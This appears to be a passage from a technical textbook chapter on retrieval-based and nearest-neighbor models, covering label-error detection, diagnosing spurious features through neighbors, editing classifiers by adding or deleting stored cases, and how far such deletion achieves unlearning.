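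Confident learning works well on standard benchmarks. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) compares it with a "label-swap audit" of a trained network. On CIFAR-10, confident learning ranked a wrong label as more suspicious than a right one 96.7% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the type of error, compared with 95.8% to 99.5% for the audit. Between 92% and 97% of the labels that confident learning flagged were wrong.

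Results on a large collection of scanned documents were much worse. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that a review of all 40,000 test pages found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of them. Confident learning, run with eleven models, estimated that between 2.0% and 6.0% of labels were wrong, and with its default settings it found less than a quarter of the bad labels. One possible reason is that annotators repeated the same mistakes, as with the poodles, and a network learns consistent mistakes as readily as correct labels.

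The number of errors a reviewer finds in a fixed number of pages depends on both the method and how common errors are. Among the 2,505 pages labeled as budgets, confident learning flagged 5.2%, or about 130 pages, and 63.5% of those flags were right. Checking 130 random pages would have found errors in about 21%. Reviewing the flagged pages therefore found about three times as many errors, but left about 450 of the roughly 530 bad labels in that category unflagged. The closest comparison for SelfClean is a test in which people checked its 50 top-ranked images and 50 random ones. They confirmed significantly more problems among the top-ranked images in nine of twelve tasks.

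### The football and the basketball players

Correctly labeled training data can still mislead a network if an irrelevant feature often accompanies a class. In the earlier example, a ResNet trained on ImageNet labeled a picture of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". Pierre Stock and Moustapha Cissé first reported this result and presented it as a sign of racial bias. Papernot and McDaniel reproduced it and retrieved the ten nearest training images from the basketball class. They showed seven Black and three white players. The ball was usually in the air, often near the top of the picture, and similar in color to the football. Many players also wore white and held their arms much as Obama did.

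Papernot and McDaniel suspected that the ball in the photograph had influenced the network's label, so they cropped it out and ran the network again. The label changed to "racket". The nearest images in that class all showed white tennis players dressed in white on green lawns, with one hand in the air. Papernot and McDaniel concluded that the ball had contributed to the first label, but noted that this didn't rule out a role for skin color.

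The retrieved images did not affect either prediction. The search covered only the predicted class, so it would return basketball players whatever the reason for the label. We can conclude little even from the seven Black players without knowing what share of the whole class shows Black players. If 70% of ImageNet's basketball photographs do, ten chosen at random would include seven on average.

The neighbors suggested a hypothesis worth testing, and the crop partly tested it. Obama's skin color was the same in both versions, so it can't by itself explain the change of label. But the crop also changed the framing, and skin color may have mattered in combination with the ball. Painting grass over the ball would test the ball's role more cleanly, and changing the skin color while leaving the ball in place would test the role of skin color.

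### When a pattern among neighbors needs an experiment

Rajani and colleagues used neighbors in the same way on text. BERT had wrongly classified "A man's feet are not touching the ground" as contradicting a sentence about a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumping into the air. The four nearest training pairs were all contradictions that mentioned colors, as in purple shorts or black boots. This suggested that BERT had learned to associate colors with contradiction. The researchers checked this with LIME, which ranked the color words among the most important to the prediction.

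They then trained BERT on additional pairs that people had minimally rewritten to change the correct label. This fixed the mistake but introduced another. For a different input, the four nearest pairs now all contained "not", suggesting that the model relied on that word, and LIME again supported the suspicion. Accuracy fell by 10% on pairs where the second sentence contained a negation but did follow from the first. That drop is stronger evidence than the four neighbors, because Rajani and colleagues report that "not" occurred in about 60% of the enlarged training data, and at that rate four random pairs would all contain it 13% of the time.

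Rajani and colleagues also claim that neighbors identify the training examples responsible for a prediction. To test this, they removed the 10% of training pairs retrieved most often and retrained BERT. Its accuracy fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% after they removed a random 10%. The frequently retrieved pairs evidently mattered as a group, but the experiment doesn't show that a particular neighbor was responsible for a particular answer.

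Neighbors can therefore suggest a feature that a network may be relying on, and counting how often the feature appears across the class can show whether it is unusually common among the neighbors. To test whether the network uses the feature, a developer has to change only that feature in the input, as Kauffmann and colleagues did when they added a logo to photographs of trucks. Even a clear result wouldn't show where the network learned the association. To test whether the basketball photographs taught it to react to a ball in the air, the developer has to change those photographs and retrain the network.

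## Changing behavior by adding or removing stored cases

A developer normally has to retrain a network to undo an association it learned from particular photographs. A model that predicts from stored cases is easier to change. Adding labeled cases can give it a new class, and deleting cases removes their votes, while the network's parameters stay the same.

Suppose the query in the six-case example shows a fox. The model can't output "fox", because no stored case has that label. A developer then adds photographs of foxes whose embeddings lie 0.3 and 0.4 from the query, and the weighted vote changes as follows.

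| Store | Cat | Dog | Fox | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original six cases | 50.5% | 49.5% | | cat |
| One fox added, at 0.3 | 38.3% | 37.5% | 24.2% | cat |
| Two foxes added | 31.2% | 30.6% | 38.2% | fox |
| Original six without the dogs | 100% | | | cat |

One fox is not enough to change the prediction, although it is the nearest case, because the three cats together outweigh it. It would have been enough with $k = 1$. Deleting both foxes restores the original probabilities exactly. The last row shows a drawback of deleting a whole class. The model now labels every photograph of a dog "cat" with a probability of 100%, and the user could detect the weak support only with a measure such as credibility.

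### Visual memory

In *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (2024), Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues built a large image classifier that a developer can edit by adding or removing stored cases. They ran the 1.28 million ImageNet training images through DINOv2, a network trained without class labels, and stored each image's embedding with its label. To classify a new image, the program retrieves the nearest cases by cosine distance and takes a vote among their labels.

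They compared four ways of weighting that vote. Their own, RankVoting, uses only a neighbor's position in the list:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{2 + i}$$

The nearest case gets a weight of 1/3, the tenth 1/12 and the hundredth about 1/100. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet.

| Voting rule | 10 neighbors | 100 neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 83.2% | 81.4% |
| Weights of $e^{-d}$ | 83.3% | 81.5% |
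| Softmax of similarity | 83.5% | 82.9% |
| RankVoting | 83.5% | 83.3% |

RankVoting and the softmax rule both reach 83.6% with the best number of neighbors, so RankVoting's advantage here is that its accuracy depends less on that number. RankVoting also ignores how far away the neighbors are, so it gives them the same weights whether the query is ordinary or very unusual.

A linear classifier trained on DINOv2's embeddings scored 86.3%, almost three percentage points more than the editable store. Geirhos and colleagues also gave the 50 nearest images and their labels to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that handles both images and text, and asked it for the answer. Gemini scored 88.5% this way, compared with 69.6% when given only the query. But Gemini doesn't add up votes, so a user can no longer calculate what each case contributed.

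### New classes, larger stores and unreliable cases

To test whether the classifier could handle new classes, the researchers added 64 to its store from NINCO, a collection designed not to overlap with ImageNet. The classifier correctly labeled 87.4% of the test images from the new classes, and its accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 83.6%. The NINCO images were farther from their nearest neighbors than the ImageNet images were, which supports the claim that they were unfamiliar to the network.

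A second experiment simulated the discovery of a new species. The store held 50 images of each of 9,999 plant and animal species, and the researchers gradually added images of one more. With none of these images, the program placed the new species in the right genus 35.2% of the time. Adding five to ten was enough to substantially improve accuracy at the species level.

Accuracy also rose with the size of the store. The smallest of three DINOv2 networks needed all 1.28 million images to match what the largest achieved with about 70,000. Geirhos and colleagues then expanded the store to about a billion images, using labels that another network had produced, so the store also contains that network's mistakes. On ImageNet-R, the collection of mostly artworks, accuracy rose from 62.8% to 73.7%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are hard to classify, it rose only from 58.8% to 61.1%, well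 below the linear classifier's 71.3%.

A developer can also remove or weaken cases that tend to mislead. The researchers classified every training image using the rest of the store, with 100 neighbors each, and counted how often each case had contributed to a wrong answer. Removing the 26,257 cases that had done so at least 128 times raised accuracy from 83.6% to 83.7%. Reducing their weight worked better. A case with $v$ wrong contributions had its vote multiplied by

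$$\gamma = \frac{1.75}{1 + v}$$

while cases with none kept their full vote. One wrong contribution reduces a vote to 88% of its weight and ten reduce it to 16%. Accuracy rose to 84.1%, although the researchers chose the number of neighbors that gave the best result on the same test images. The formula also ignores how often a case is right. A hub that contributes to 1,000 decisions, ten of them wrong, loses as much weight as a case that is wrong in all ten of its decisions.

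### Embeddings trained without real images

Geirhos and colleagues describe deletion from the store as perfect unlearning, except for images on which the network itself trained.

In *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by training the network only on procedural images, which short computer programs generate from abstract shapes and textures. In their best version, the program cuts a mask from one such image, uses it to combine two others, and then blends several of the results. The network learns to give part of an image an embedding similar to that of the whole. The photographs and their labels go only into the store.

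The table compares nearest-neighbor accuracy for networks of the same design. Places is a collection of photographs of scenes.

| Training images | Flowers | Birds (CUB) | Food | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.4% | 55.2% | 64.5% | 68.9% |
| Places | 59.5% | 19.1% | 47.8% | 47.3% |
| Procedural | 75.2% | 27.1% | 48.7% | 37.9% |
| None (random parameters) | 11.2% | 1.9% | 5.3% | 1.8% |

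The procedural network recognized flowers, birds and food better than the network trained on scenes, but on ImageNet it trailed the network trained on ImageNet itself by 31 points. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to objects whose parts look different from each other. A network that has seen bicycles gives the hub and spokes of a wheel similar embeddings, while the procedural network separates them and may match a part to something similar on another object. On seven of ten medical image collections, the best of several procedural networks matched or beat the results published by the collections' creators.

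Deleting a photograph from this system leaves exactly the model that would have existed if it had never been stored. The researchers could therefore test the effect of each ImageNet photograph without retraining, by removing it and checking every test prediction. Removing a photograph changed any prediction for fewer than 0.6% of the stored images, or at most about 7,700. The researchers treat the rest as private, but that is true only for the test images they used, since a query almost identical to a stored photograph might well get a different answer without it.

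### Swapping stores in language models

A developer can adapt a nearest-neighbor language model to a new subject by changing its store of cases. Khandelwal and colleagues trained a network on Wikipedia and tested it on a collection of books, where its perplexity was 34.84. Adding a store built from other books reduced this to 20.47. A network trained on books had a perplexity of 11.89, so the store closed a little over 60% of the gap. The retrieved cases also had much more influence on each predicted word, with a best mixing weight of 0.65 compared with 0.25 on Wikipedia text.

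Specialized subjects often have too little text for a good store. In *Adaptation Approaches for Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, Bhardwaj, Polovets and Sunkara (2022) therefore searched a small store for the new subject alongside a large one from Wikipedia. They also trained small added layers in the network and a second network that re-scored the neighbors. Across seven subjects, the combination improved perplexity by an average of 16% over using the small store alone. They warn that changing the network can make its new query vectors incompatible with vectors already in the store. Recomputing a large store for every subject would take a lot of memory, so they chose added layers that leave the original parameters unchanged.

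### Removing text on request

*SILO Language Models* (Min, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) introduced SILO, which separates text by legal risk. Its 1.3-billion-parameter network trains only on text with few legal restrictions, which in the main version means public-domain text and permissively licensed software. Copyrighted books, news and private records go into the store instead, and their owners can ask to have them removed.

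The table gives perplexities on text unlike most of the training data. Each store contains the same kind of text as the test. Pythia is a network of similar size that was trained mostly on higher-risk text and is tested here without a store.

| Test text | SILO without a store | SILO with a store | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
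| Books | 19.3 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Average of eight collections | 19.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

Min and colleagues tested the effect of removing stored text by measuring SILO's perplexity on each of the seven Harry Potter novels. Perplexity averaged 12.9 when the store held the other six novels. It rose to 16.5 when they left out the whole series, close to the network's 17.4 without any store. Other books in the store presumably account for the remaining difference. Because the novel being tested was never in the store, the experiment measures how much the rest of the series helps to predict it, and doesn't test whether SILO could still reproduce a novel after its removal.

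Once a text is removed from the store, it can't contribute votes. While it is there, SILO may copy from it, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may still need the owner's permission to store it.

Newer models apply the same separation to individual facts. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes moving facts about people, places and other entities to a database before training. The network learns to look them up, and the training loss excludes the retrieved values to discourage memorization. *Co-LMLM* (2026) reports that deleting entries from such a model's memory passed a standard unlearning test without harming its other abilities, while a method that altered the parameters did harm them. Passing means that a statistical test found no significant difference (p > 0.05) from a model trained without the forgotten examples,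 which does not show that the two are the same.

### The reach and cost of an edit

An edit that corrects one answer can change others. Suppose a nearest-neighbor classifier with $k = 1$ stores a photograph of a cat at 0 and one of a dog at 10, so it labels everything below 5 "cat". It mislabels a photograph of a dog at 4, and the developer adds that photograph to the store. The boundary moves from 5 to 2, and every query between 2 and 5 changes to "dog", including any that show cats. Before keeping an edit, a developer should check its effect on other labeled examples nearby.

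Large stores also slow a model down. In one test by Min and colleagues, the network alone processed about 1,829 tokens per second. The speed fell to 184 with 51 million stored tokens and to 32 with 410 million, while perplexity improved from 16.8 to 15.0. Their machine read data from disk very slowly, which exaggerates the difference. Compressing the vectors reduced disk use to less than 2% of the original with little loss of accuracy.

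Images are easier to store because each one needs only one vector. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues needed about 2 gigabytes for ImageNet, with 384 numbers per image. At that size, a billion images would take about 1.5 terabytes. In their research code, the neighbor search took about twice as long as a linear classifier. But preparing the store took 1.5 hours on one graphics processor, while training the classifier took four days of processor time.

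### When deletion is full removal

Deleting case $i$ removes all of its influence if the result is the same as retraining without it. In the notation of the earlier tests,

$$f(\theta, S_{-i}) = f(\theta_{-i}, S_{-i})$$

for every possible query. This holds when the case played no part in training the network, because $\theta$ and $\theta_{-i}$ are then the same.

| Situation | What deleting the case from the store removes |
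|---|---|
| The network never trained on the case | All of its influence, if nothing else computed from it remains |
| The network trained on the case | Its vote, but not its effect on the embeddings |
| Near copies remain in the store | Its own vote, but not those of the copies |
| The case belongs to a twin system's retriever | Its appearance in explanations |
| A Memory Decoder has already learned from the store | Nothing |

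Research on making networks forget whole classes suggests that a class's effect on the embeddings is hard to remove. In one set of results from *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), a linear classifier trained on the embeddings of altered networks still recognized ten "forgotten" classes 80% to 100% of the time, about as well as the original network had. This alone doesn't prove the networks retained information about those classes, since DINOv2's embeddings also separated the unfamiliar NINCO classes well. Comparisons with retrained networks are better evidence. In plots from *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (2025), networks retrained without one CIFAR-10 class placed its images among those of similar classes, whereas several unlearning methods left them in a distinct group. Deleting cases from a store doesn't change the network, so it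 leaves any such group intact.

Deleting a stored case may not change the model's answer if the store also holds a near copy. If the nearest cat in the six-case store had a near copy at distance 0.52, deleting the original would leave cat ahead with 50.2% of the vote. Without the copy, the same deletion would change the answer to dog. Someone who asks a company to remove a photograph may therefore see no change until the company also finds and deletes the cropped and resized versions.

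Values computed from a case may also remain after the case is deleted. To find unreliable cases, Geirhos and colleagues took each misclassified training image and reduced the weights of the neighbors that had contributed to the error. If that image were later deleted, those weights would stay reduced unless someone recalculated them. Khandelwal and colleagues used a sample of stored vectors to divide their store into regions for faster searching, so a deleted vector could still slightly affect which cases the search finds. If the original file remains on disk, the next rebuild of the store will bring the case back.

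*Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) tests separately whether a fact deleted from the database is still stored in the model's parameters and whether it can be recovered from the remaining entries. The audit first tests the model with retrieval switched off. A correct answer suggests that the parameters still hold the fact, though it could also be a lucky guess. The audit then repeats the question with retrieval switched on. If the model answers correctly only with retrieval on, it probably recovered the answer from another entry, such as one that lists the same person under a different name.
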